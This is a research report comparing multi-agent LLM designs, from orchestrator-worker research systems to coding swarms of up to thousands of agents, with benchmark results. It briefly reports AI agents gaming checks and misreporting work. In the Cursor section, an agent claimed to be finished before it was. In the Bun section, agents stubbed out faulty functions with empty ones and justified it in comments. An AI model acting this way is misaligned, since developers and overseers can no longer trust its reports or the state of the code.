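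Akay and colleagues designed their system for such collections too. If the workers' reports don't fit in one context, the system merges similar reports in groups and then merges the results, until a single answer remains. None of the test questions required this, so the experiment didn't test how much information survives several layers of merging, which a central system with very many workers would need. The researchers also built the coordinator themselves, and newer models have superseded the ones they used.

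Anthropic has published a comparable result for more recent models, which The Decoder covers in *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. Claude Fable 5 plans the work, and cheaper Sonnet 5 agents carry it out. Anthropic reports that on BrowseComp, this team reached 96% of the performance of Fable 5 working alone, at 46% of the cost.

In 2025, Anthropic presented a strong lead model with cheaper workers as a way to get much better answers for more tokens. In the newer comparison, the same design gives slightly worse answers for less money. The two results come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend, though they would fit the idea that stronger models gain less from a team. The newer comparison also doesn't test Sonnet 5 alone. If Sonnet 5 came close to 96%, the planner would be adding little.

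### Training an orchestrator to use workers

Anthropic wrote better prompts to teach its lead agent to delegate, whereas Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained its model to delegate. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has a mode called Agent Swarm, in which the model creates workers and runs them in parallel. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it as the only industrial system in its collection whose developer publicly reports training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely.

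Moonshot calls its version Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. A model rewarded simply for using many workers could start many of them without giving them anything useful to do. Moonshot therefore uses a measure called critical steps, which counts the steps along the longest path through the work.

Suppose the orchestrator takes two steps to assign a task, three workers take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and the orchestrator takes three more to combine the results. The total is 57 steps, but the longest path is only 2 + 30 + 3 = 35. If the orchestrator splits the 30-step part evenly between two workers, the total stays at 57 and the longest path falls to 20. Adding ten workers with trivial tasks instead would leave the longest path at 35. The measure favours dividing work in ways that shorten the wait for the slowest worker, the same delay that held up Anthropic's lead agent.

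Critical steps do not measure the quality of an answer. An orchestrator could reduce their number by cutting off a long but necessary investigation, so training also has to reward good results.

According to Moonshot, K2.5 can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps. If a run reached both limits, workers would average about 15 steps each in K2.5 and 13 in K2.6, which is about the effort Anthropic's rules allow one worker in a simple comparison. Such a run would be a very wide search made up of short tasks, suited to questions that divide into many similar parts.

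The numbers are limits on what the software allows, not measurements of how well it works with that many agents. According to the survey, Moonshot has also not published enough about its data and training method for others to reproduce the result. Summaries from 300 workers could also take up much of the orchestrator's context window.

*SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, provides an independent measure of how well K2.5 uses its workers. It reports the average number of workers running at once and the "parallelism gain", which is the time the work would take if the agents ran one after another, divided by the time it actually took. K2.5 ran the most workers at once on average, but its parallelism gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

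Running more workers at once helps little if the orchestrator still has to wait for one of them, or if several repeat the same work. Parallelism gain also differs from speed-up over a single agent. If five workers each spend ten minutes on the same search, the parallelism gain is close to 5, although one agent could have finished just as quickly.

### Advice to use fewer agents

By January 2026, Anthropic was warning developers that many multi-agent systems would work better as a single agent. It had seen development teams spend months on elaborate designs and then get equivalent results from one agent with a better prompt. In one experiment, agents acting as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

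The guidance recommends using several agents when irrelevant material crowds the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, or when one agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions. It advises developers to divide work by the information each agent needs. Separate agents can research the Asian and European markets, but the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes how the feature works.

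Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) recommends that companies merge many of their existing subagents into one main agent. This agent loads "skills", packages of instructions for particular jobs, only when it needs them. In comparisons across several business deployments, it frequently did better than a team of subagents, and often cost less and responded faster. One company's customer service agent relied on about a dozen specialist subagents, which slowed its replies and made their style inconsistent.

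KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news report on the October guidance, adds that one customer measured about twice the speed of its previous multi-agent system. It also lists typical problems in large organisations: departments build overlapping subagents, each department improves its own part while nobody measures the overall result, and the agents end up arranged like the organisation chart, whether or not the task divides that way.

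These are again the developer's own findings, from customers it does not name, and the published summary gives no scores. Anthropic sells tokens, so its advice to use fewer is somewhat more believable than a claim that more agents are better, but the advice also promotes its own skills feature. Most of the examples concern customer service and similar business tasks, where a conversation needs a single consistent set of facts. Anthropic still uses an orchestrator for research and recommends subagents for parallel tasks whose working material the system can discard afterwards.

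The advice changed partly because models improved. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* explains that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date. A separate planner makes sense for a model that loses track of its plan, but it adds a needless handoff once the model can keep track by itself.

When developers need several agents, Anthropic suggests starting with an orchestrator, because it suits the widest range of problems with the least coordination overhead. One explanation, from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), is that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with a clear request and a clear response, and have more trouble when they deal with each other as lasting peers without a hierarchy. An orchestrator treats its workers like tools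 when it sends them a brief and gets back a report.

However, Anthropic prefers peers with a shared store over an orchestrator when one worker's discovery should change what another looks for. For example, a worker reading academic papers might come across an important researcher whose company another worker ought to examine. The store also keeps working if one agent stops, whereas the failure of an orchestrator halts the whole system. But peers can get caught in loops, responding to each other's latest notes and using up tokens without getting closer to an answer.

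## Coding projects with tens to thousands of agents

In a research team, one lead agent can write the report, while many agents write a large program. They may work on the same code for days, and any change can break what another agent has written. In 2026, several developers described how they organised such projects, which used between 16 and about 2,000 agents.

### Twenty equal agents and one lock

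The code editor company Cursor wanted to know whether ten times the computation would give ten times the useful work. Its main test project was a web browser that agents had to write from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* gave the company's first account in January 2026.

Cursor began with agents of equal status because it expected a fixed plan to be too rigid. The agents coordinated through a shared file, where each could see what the others were doing, claim a task and update its status. Only one agent could hold the file's lock at a time, which prevented two agents from claiming the same task.

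Agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, crashed while holding it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents did the work of two or three. Even when agents used the lock correctly, they spent most of their time waiting for it. If each task takes ten minutes and requires the lock for four of them, a team of any size can do the work of at most 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 agents, because only one agent can hold the lock at a time.

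Cursor then replaced the lock with a check at write time. Any agent could read the file, but its write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard feature or for the browser as a whole, and they worked for long periods without making progress.

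Mieczkowski and colleagues could hardly have seen this second problem in their experiment, because their agents had a fixed list of tasks to finish, whereas Cursor's agents had to decide for themselves what work the browser needed next.

### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers each completed a task without communicating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and any new cycle started afresh.

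Lin's February 2026 follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes earlier versions that failed. In one, a planner wrote the whole plan and an "executor" carried it out with workers. The system had to wait for its slowest worker, as the lead in Anthropic's research system did, and could not correct a bad plan until the next cycle. In another, one agent planned and executed continuously. It paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and claimed to be finished before it was. Lin thinks this agent had too many duties and lists nine, from planning and research to merging code.

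In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a sub-planner, which can divide its part again. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends one report, including any concerns or departures from the instructions, to the planner that requested the task. According to the follow-up, Cursor dropped the judge before it adopted this design, but the January account describes the judge and sub-planners as parts of one system.

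The layers reduce the number of reports that a single orchestrator has to fit in its context window. If every planner directs ten agents, three levels of planners can direct 1,000 workers while no planner reads more than ten reports in a round. But each level summarises the one below, so details can be lost. Lin does not measure how often this happens.

Cursor also removed an "integrator", an agent that checked quality and merged every worker's changes. It had become a bottleneck because changes from hundreds of workers had to pass through it, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. The final system therefore centralizes planning much more than merging.

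Lin concludes that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle". With too little, agents conflict, duplicate work and drift from the goal, and with too much, the system becomes fragile. This is a reasonable summary of what Cursor saw, but the company was also changing models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, and repeatedly rewriting its prompts. Lin says the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them. Some of the improvement after Cursor introduced planners may have come from the new models and prompts.

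### Speed and tolerated errors

The browser system ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour and 10 million tool calls in total. In an interview with Willison, he described about 2,000 agents running at once and thousands of commits an hour. According to the follow-up, each run had its own machine and most peaked at several hundred agents, so the 2,000 may have been spread over several runs. Even if all of the project's nearly 30,000 commits came from that week, the average would be about 180 an hour, far below either peak.

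Cursor at first required every commit to be free of errors. A single typo could stop the whole system, because many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and overwrite each other's repairs. The company then let errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady, but gives no figure. He recommends a separate clean-up pass before release.

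In the simple model of errors and checks, any error that survives ruins the result. Cursor's errors were temporary, so their number depended on how quickly agents fixed them. For example, if 5% of 1,000 commits an hour introduce an error and each error lasts half an hour, about 25 errors are present at any moment. Doubling the commits would raise that to 50, which is still manageable unless repairs also become slower. But agents can only fix errors that somebody notices. They get an error message when a program does not compile (translate into a form the computer can run), but not when a report gives half a year's revenue for Company 7.

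Other limits came mostly from the hardware and tools, not from how the agents were organized. Hundreds of agents compiling the browser at once overloaded the machine's disk. Git and Rust's standard build tool also use shared locks, which cause little trouble for one developer but a lot for hundreds of agents. A later run split the browser into parts that could compile separately, and worked several times faster.

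The initial instructions mattered more as the number of agents grew, because with poor instructions, more agents did more of the wrong work. An early version of the browser had a design that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. The agents were told to implement web standards and spent their time on features that few sites use.

Lin reports that the final design scales linearly in tokens, which measure effort rather than finished features. He does not publish a comparison of how much of the browser worked after runs with different numbers of agents, such as 50 and 500, so the company's original question about ten times the computation remains partly open.

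### What outsiders found in the browser

Many developers doubted Cursor's announcement, especially after seeing that the project's automated tests were failing and that it had no build instructions. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he built the browser on his own computer once Cursor had added instructions, and that it opened a working window. Google's home page looked mostly right, but its buttons lacked their usual style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. On Willison's own site, several closing quotation marks appeared where there should have been one.

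He was impressed, and took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine. Lin acknowledges that the agents used some outside components they could have written themselves. A later run explicitly prohibited certain libraries.

*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune article, describes the browser as buggy and incomplete. Cursor's chief executive claimed only that it "kind of works", and a Cursor engineer said he would not replace Chrome with it. These accounts confirm that hundreds of agents produced a large program that runs. Nobody outside the company has measured the code's quality relative to the trillions of tokens used to produce it.

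Besides the browser, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* lists a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million lines of code and an Excel clone with 1.6 million, but gives no evidence of how well they work. Cursor's agents also spent more than three weeks moving the company's editor from one web framework to another. The result passed the early automatic checks but needed careful review. A smaller change, which made video rendering 25 times faster, was good enough for Cursor to merge into a product.

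### A compiler without an orchestrator

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project from February 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler without a planner or internet access.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by writing a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. An agent that finished its task merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. A new session then started with an empty context. The agents otherwise communicated only through the notes and progress files they left in the project. Their changes often conflicted, but they usually managed to resolve the conflicts.

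Equal agents with locks had failed at Cursor. One likely reason they worked here is that each task had its own lock, so sixteen agents with different tasks did not have to wait for each other, and a forgotten lock would block only one task. Agents also had less to decide, because they could see from the tests what was still broken. They usually took the next obvious problem, and a hard one stayed on the list of failures until an agent solved it. The projects also used different models, so the locks may not explain all of the difference.

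Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, since agents would solve the wrong problem if a test was wrong. He kept the printed output short to save context, and gave agents a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests. An agent got the same sample on every run, so it could tell whether its own change had broken something. Samples differed between agents, so together they covered much more of the test suite. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

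He also gave some agents special jobs. One removed duplicate code, another wrote documentation, and a third criticised the design and reorganised the program. No agent directed the others, but a person decided these jobs were needed.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million to produce a compiler of 100,000 lines. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

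The compiler also has clear gaps. It calls GCC, a long-established free compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output was too large. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable, and Anthropic's demonstration used GCC's. Even with every optimisation on, the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*.

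### When every agent met the same bug

The agents divided the work easily while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. Once they had passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents did no better than one.

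Carlini split the work again by using GCC as a compiler he knew to be correct. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the second group. If it failed, the agent could move some of those files back to GCC and try again. By halving the group each time, for example, it could narrow 64 suspect files to one in six steps.

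Because the selections were random, different agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some files compiled correctly on their own but failed in combination, so the agents also had to search for bad pairs.

This episode is some of the clearest evidence of what an orchestrator would have to do. The agents could divide up tasks that were already separate, but when the tasks overlapped, a person found a new way to split them. Carlini doesn't report whether a planning agent could have done the same. The new division relied on comparison with a finished, correct compiler, and most new projects have no equivalent.

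### Porting Bun with two reviewers for every change

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger project with much tighter control. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its 535,496 lines were written in the language Zig. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to rewrite them in Rust, which prevents many common memory errors.

He ran about 50 workflows in Claude Code over 11 days in May 2026, mostly using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Each workflow was a loop that handed out one kind of task, such as translating a file or fixing a failed test. One agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, 16 such groups, or 64 agents, worked at once.

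Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within two minutes, agents were undoing each other's work because some used git commands that set aside or erase every uncommitted change in a shared copy of the code. He banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies.

When the translation was complete, none of it worked. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which a workflow grouped by file and divided among the agents. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify it. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

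The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that made it. In one case, an agent passed memory to a library that would use it later, but Rust would have released the memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

Bun's existing tests are written in TypeScript, so they worked for both versions. They contain more than a million individual checks. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

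The agents and tests still missed 19 known regressions, features that had worked in Zig and broke in Rust. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust removes one type of check from release versions, and the agents put a necessary step inside such a check. The step ran during testing but was missing from the released program. Reviewers that run the same model as the writer may well miss the same errors, although a human reviewer could also have overlooked this one.

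The port cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, but he did not test this. The port is in real use. Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it ran on the new version of Bun.

### Google's Teamwork and swarm

Google has built similar arrangements into Antigravity, its software for programming with agents. Antigravity's Teamwork feature uses "patterns", which specify the agents' roles and the standards their work must meet before it can proceed. According to Infobae's *Google Antigravity y Gemini 3.7 Flash resuelven problemas de ingeniería con agentes* (2026), agents criticise each other's proposals before building on them, and the system sets the number of agents during the run.

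Google says Teamwork built a simulated processor that starts a small operating system, with a timing error of 0.71%. Diario TI's *Google lanza Teamwork* notes that no independent audit accompanied this figure. Public repositories contain some of the changes Google describes in other projects, but they can't show how much of the work the agents did on their own.

The swarm feature, which Google previewed in November 2026, is closer to a team of peers. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that divide a task and coordinate through a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering* adds that each agent has an isolated workspace, so that edits do not collide, and that verifiers run tests and challenge proposed changes. Users can also have a stronger model lead the design while faster ones make routine edits, which gives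 the stronger model part of an orchestrator's job.

International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet, With Swarm Tool* reports that Google tested the feature internally for five weeks. Google's main demonstration was an interactive 3D exhibition about the building of the Eiffel Tower. This is too little evidence to judge whether the message board helps. Google's team warns that parallel agents use up a customer's quota much faster than ordinary chat, according to The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers*.

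### Planner, repository or test

All these systems keep agents from overwriting each other's work, but they differ in where the tasks come from.

| Project | Agents at once | Where tasks come from | How agents avoid collisions | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's first design | 20 | Each agent chooses | One lock on a shared file | No separate check described |
| Cursor's final design | Hundreds, perhaps 2,000 | Planners and sub-planners | Own copy of the code for each worker | Other agents fix errors later |
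| C compiler | 16 | Failing tests, from which agents choose | One claim file per task | Test suites and comparison with GCC |
| Bun port | Up to 64 | Files, compiler errors and failed tests, which a workflow hands out | Four copies of the code and a ban on risky git commands | Two reviewers, then Bun's tests |
| Google's swarm | Not published | Agents divide the task, sometimes under a lead | Separate workspaces and a message board | Verifier agents that run tests |

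The compiler and Bun projects had a long list of separate problems and an automatic way to tell when each was solved, which Cursor's browser project largely lacked. Agents working from such a list needed little direction. A workflow could assign the Bun tasks without interpreting them, and the compiler agents could choose their own tasks. Cursor had published web standards to work from, but planners had to turn them into tasks and decide which came first.

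This suggests that the need for an orchestrator depends less on the number of agents than on whether the work is already divided. Sixteen agents got stuck when nobody divided the kernel task, while 64 agents worked through 16,000 compiler errors with no model planning the whole job. But three projects with different models, goals and budgets aren't enough to establish a rule.

People also did much of the central coordination. Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Cursor did not intervene in its week-long run, but rewrote the instructions between runs. A description such as "no orchestrator" therefore applies only to the agents.

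### No control groups

None of these developers ran the same project with a single agent and the same budget. The compiler took 16 agents two weeks, so one agent would have needed up to 32 weeks for the same amount of work. The team plausibly saved a lot of time, but it is unknown whether it also wrote a better compiler than a single agent would have. Carlini did try earlier models. Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project, so the newer model clearly helped, however much using many agents contributed.

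The published projects are also a selected sample. A company has little reason to describe a swarm that cost $100,000 and produced a program that never ran, and no one knows how many such attempts there were. Cursor's account is more useful than most because it includes the designs that failed, though only as steps towards one that worked.

All three companies sell what they describe. Cursor turned its browser research into a feature for paying users, which it announced in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both released multi-agent tools in the week of Carlini's post. Sumner discloses that Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and that he works there. Anthropic's documentation says its agent teams use more tokens than workers that report to one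 main agent, so customers who choose teams will usually pay more.

Cursor could compare planners and peers fairly by running its final model and prompts twice on the same browser project, once with planners and once with equal agents that claim tasks through separate files, as in the compiler project. Both teams would get the same number of tokens, and hidden tests would score the two browsers. Repeating this often enough to rule out chance would be very expensive at trillions of tokens a run, but a smaller program would be enough.

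## Experiments with hundreds of agents or more

Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one browser, but a large number of agents is not always a large team. It can mean

- a team, in which all the agents work on one task and somebody has to combine their results,
- separate jobs, in which each agent or small group finishes a task that doesn't depend on the others, or
- a crowd, in which agents pursue goals of their own but affect each other.

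Separate jobs are the easiest to scale. If one agent can write a report on one company, a thousand agents can write a thousand such reports without communicating. To write a single report together, they would have to make all their parts fit. A crowd of agents has no common result, so researchers measure how well its members do.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on an internal platform. Without evidence that they shared a task, the total doesn't show how large any team was. For example, 3,000 people each running ten agents on their own work would produce the same total.

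### Early systems and a levelling-off curve

Two systems from 2024 are often cited as proof that very large numbers of agents can work together. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced the larger one, MacNet, which arranges agents in a network where they reflect on a piece of work and refine it. The paper reports that MacNet supports more than a thousand agents and that irregular networks do better than regular ones.

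The MacNet paper reports that performance follows a logistic curve as the number of agents grows, rising slowly, then steeply, and finally leveling off. Most of the agents in a thousand-agent system may therefore hardly improve the result. Adding agents also adds rounds of revision, and so more computation. Showing that the number of agents itself matters would require a comparison in which a single agent revises its work equally often and does worse. In MASLab's comparison on short questions, MacNet did not consistently outperform a single model.

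Other researchers have found that performance can fall as well as level off. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) calls the evidence on scale mixed, and contrasts MacNet's curve with work in which additional calls to a model did not always help. Majority voting can cause such a fall. If a model choosing between two answers is right 40% of the time, the majority of three independent votes is right 35% of the time, and the majority of five is right 32% of the time. More votes help on questions the model usually gets right and hurt on the rest, so accuracy on a set containing both kinds can rise and then fall as votes are added.

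The other system, MegaAgent, had up to 590 agents. Akay and colleagues describe them as cooperating by dividing a task over several levels, which resembles Cursor's planners and sub-planners. The number shows how many agents the software could organise, but not whether they did better than a smaller group or a single agent.

### Agreeing is easier than dividing up

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can organise themselves when each can message only its neighbours in a network. No agent sees the whole network or directs the others. The agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, then each gives a final answer. A run succeeds only if all the answers fit together.

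The five tasks are standard problems from distributed computing. For three of the ten models, the table gives the share of runs solved on networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents.

| Task | What the agents have to do | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Leader election | Exactly one says it is the leader | 89% | 96% | 86% |
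| Matching | Form pairs until no two unpaired agents are neighbours | 75% | 55% | 12% |
| Vertex cover | Choose coordinators so that every link has one at an end, with none to spare | 73% | 40% | 22% |
| Colouring | Each join a group that no neighbour has joined | 62% | 58% | 5% |

The agents nearly always agreed on a common value, but had much more trouble choosing different groups from their neighbours. Colouring is a simple version of dividing up work, since the groups can stand for jobs that neighbours should not duplicate. The three agents in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment failed at a similar problem when they all claimed the same function. However, the tasks also differed in the number of rounds. Consensus and leader election had enough rounds for information to travel between any two agents, while the other tasks had four to six, depending on the size of the network.

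Success fell as the networks grew, and was close to zero at 100 agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much of this decline could come from the scoring rather than from worse coordination. If each agent does its part correctly 98% of the time regardless of network size, and errors are independent, the whole network succeeds 72% of the time with 16 agents and 13% with 100. The decline would be smaller in a project where a wrong part can be repaired later.

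The main results compare models with each other, not with a single agent. One agent with a map of the network could solve the colouring task by going through the agents in any order and putting each in a group that none of its neighbours has joined. A free group always exists because the task allows one more group than the largest number of neighbours any agent has. The task is difficult only because the agents choose at the same time with partial information. An orchestrator that could see the whole network would remove this difficulty, at least while the map fits in its context window.

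### Combining scattered information

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared teams with a single agent. They split the data for each problem equally among a team's 2 to 100 agents, so that no member could solve it alone. Every agent had to submit the complete answer. The agents communicated by direct message, broadcast or shared files, depending on the run, and decided for themselves what to share.

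The 30 tasks come in three levels. In the simplest, one agent can collect a short result from each of the others. Finding the highest revenue would be such a task if each agent held one company's accounts. In the second level, each agent mainly needs information from its neighbours, for example to calculate a running total. In the third, any agent may need data from any other, for example to sort one long list. An ordinary program could do all of these tasks, so the scores measure how well language models coordinate through text.

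The single agent received all the data at once. The table gives success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with the single agent's result first and the team's second.

| Number of agents in the team | Collecting results | Exchanging with neighbours | Exchanging with everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 90.0% / 62.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 73.3% / 22.0% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
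| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 6.0% | 26.7% / 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% / 10.0% | 13.3% / 5.0% | 10.0% / 0% |

The single agent's score falls too, because the amount of data grows with the team. A hundred agents hold 50 times as much data as two, and the single agent has to read all of it. The teams did not outscore the single agent at any of the six sizes tested, although the small share each member reads should have given them an advantage at the larger sizes.

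Teams using DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models, had an average success rate of 61.2% with two agents and 18.1% with 100. Teams of 100 still succeeded 40.6% of the time on the simplest tasks, but teams of 50 or more never succeeded on the hardest ones.

The paper's tables list different scores for GPT-OSS. Teams of two average 61.7% in the comparison with a single agent but 34.4% in the overall results. A single agent with the same data averages 88.9%, so the teams score lower in either case, but it's unclear by how much.

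The scoring also favours the single agent, which has to produce only one right answer, while every agent in a team of 100 has to be right. An orchestrator-worker system likewise needs only its final answer to be right. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek's teams had a success rate of 62% and a partial score of 88%. The partial score for these tasks is the share of agents whose answer was close enough to the right one, so the gap may mean that many runs failed because of a few wrong agents. Liu, Yang and colleagues instead take it as evidence that the agents had nearly all the information but could not combine it.

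Their examination of about 300 runs found three kinds of failure, and some runs had more than one. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before they had enough information. For example, one agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 others and answered 208 instead of 114. In 30%, the agents disagreed at the end. One team of 100 submitted 12 different answers, although 86 of its members agreed. In 29%, an agent had received all the data but still calculated wrongly.

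An orchestrator could prevent some of the early answers by counting the reports it has received. Peers could do the same with a fixed rule for when to stop work. Neither method would correct wrong calculations.

As teams grew, each agent wrote to more of the others but reached a much smaller share of the team. With two DeepSeek agents, each sent the other about three messages per run. With 100, each sent an average of 0.14 messages to each of the others, or about 14 in total. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts, and the other two models did best with individual messages.

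Some teams of peers chose a leader. When 20 DeepSeek agents looked for the largest number, they sent nearly all of their messages to one agent, which collected the results. The prompts contained general hints about the structure of the task, so the agents did not invent this arrangement entirely on their own. Liu, Yang and colleagues report that on the hardest tasks, such a leader made the results worse because it received more data than it could handle. An orchestrator can become a bottleneck in the same way.

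### Up to 512 agents on a growing set of tasks

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) tested groups of 8 to 512 agents running GPT-4o-mini. They compared seven layouts, including a chain, a star with one agent at the centre, a hierarchy with several levels, and a network in which every agent can message every other. They drew the tasks from existing tests of question answering, reasoning, programming and planning.

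Venkatesh and Cui created more tasks as they added agents, aiming for five agents per task to keep all of them busy. Their formula gives five tasks for eight agents and 105 for 512. The tasks are related, and some depend on others, but the largest run is closer to a hundred linked teams of five than to one team of 512. Kim and colleagues' tests, which used up to nine agents, covered teams of about five agents.

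Venkatesh and Cui recorded how one agent's statement led others to revise it, contradict it, merge it with other statements or hand out further work. Most of these chains were short, but a few were very long. In the range where their formula for chain length applies, a chain twice as long is about 4.7 times as rare. The length of the longest chains grew with the number of agents *N* roughly as *N*^0.85, while the largest number of statements an agent merged in one step grew only as *N*^0.42. At these rates, going from 8 to 512 agents would make the longest chains about 34 times as long and the largest merges about six times as large.

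Larger groups brought together a smaller share of the discussions they started. Short chains among few agents had about 21 merges for every 100 steps that extended a discussion, while the longest chains among 512 agents had only seven. The busiest tenth of agents also did more of the work in larger groups, 29% in groups of 512 compared with 17% in groups of eight.

The agents' small context windows could explain part of this. Each agent could read only 4,000 tokens and write up to 1,000, so four full-length statements would fill its window and leave no room for instructions. Current flagship models can read about 250 times as much. Merging would still become harder at some size, but probably a much larger one.

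Venkatesh and Cui tested whether the lack of merging was harmful by making agents merge their results whenever a discussion had grown too far without it. Success rates rose by a relative 2% to 12%, with the largest gains in planning tasks among densely connected agents. A 12% relative gain would raise a success rate of 45% to about 50%.

Hierarchies had the highest success rate with all four models tested. With GPT-4o-mini, they solved 53% of tasks, compared with 48% when every agent could message every other, 47% with one agent at the centre and 43% in a chain. Groups with one central agent did no better than fully connected groups with any of the four models. This would fit the idea that several levels of coordinators avoid the bottleneck of a single coordinator. But each rate combines results from groups of different sizes, so the rates can't show whether the advantage grows with the number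 of agents. There is also no baseline for one agent working alone.

The study's numbers need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them. One table gives 411,300 chains of activity and another gives about 170,000. A third lists 64 separately fitted exponents, for four layouts in 16 combinations of task and activity. In all 16, the exponent is lower than the chain's by exactly 0.16 for the star, 0.10 for the hierarchy and 0.30 for the densely connected network. Separate estimates from noisy runs would almost never differ by the same amounts every time.

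### Crowds without a common goal

Agents in a large group may work for different people and have no reason to help each other. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, with a population of 512. A language model wrote a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program, and the agents that played against each other were these programs, not language models running in a loop. The programs could not communicate, and each received only the number of players that had cooperated in the previous round.

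Half of the instructions asked the model for a strategy that served the group, and the other half asked for one that served the individual player. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the first game, players decide whether to contribute to a common fund, which is doubled and shared equally. In the second, everyone benefits if at least half of the players contribute. In the third, players harvest a resource that regrows only if enough of them show restraint.

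Willis and colleagues then simulated users who compare results and tend to copy the model and instructions of someone who earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the outcome depended heavily on how many programs played in each group. In the table, welfare ranges from 0%, the worst possible total for the group, to 100%, the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-serving instructions, groups of 4 | Users with group-serving instructions, groups of 64 |
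|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Shared threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

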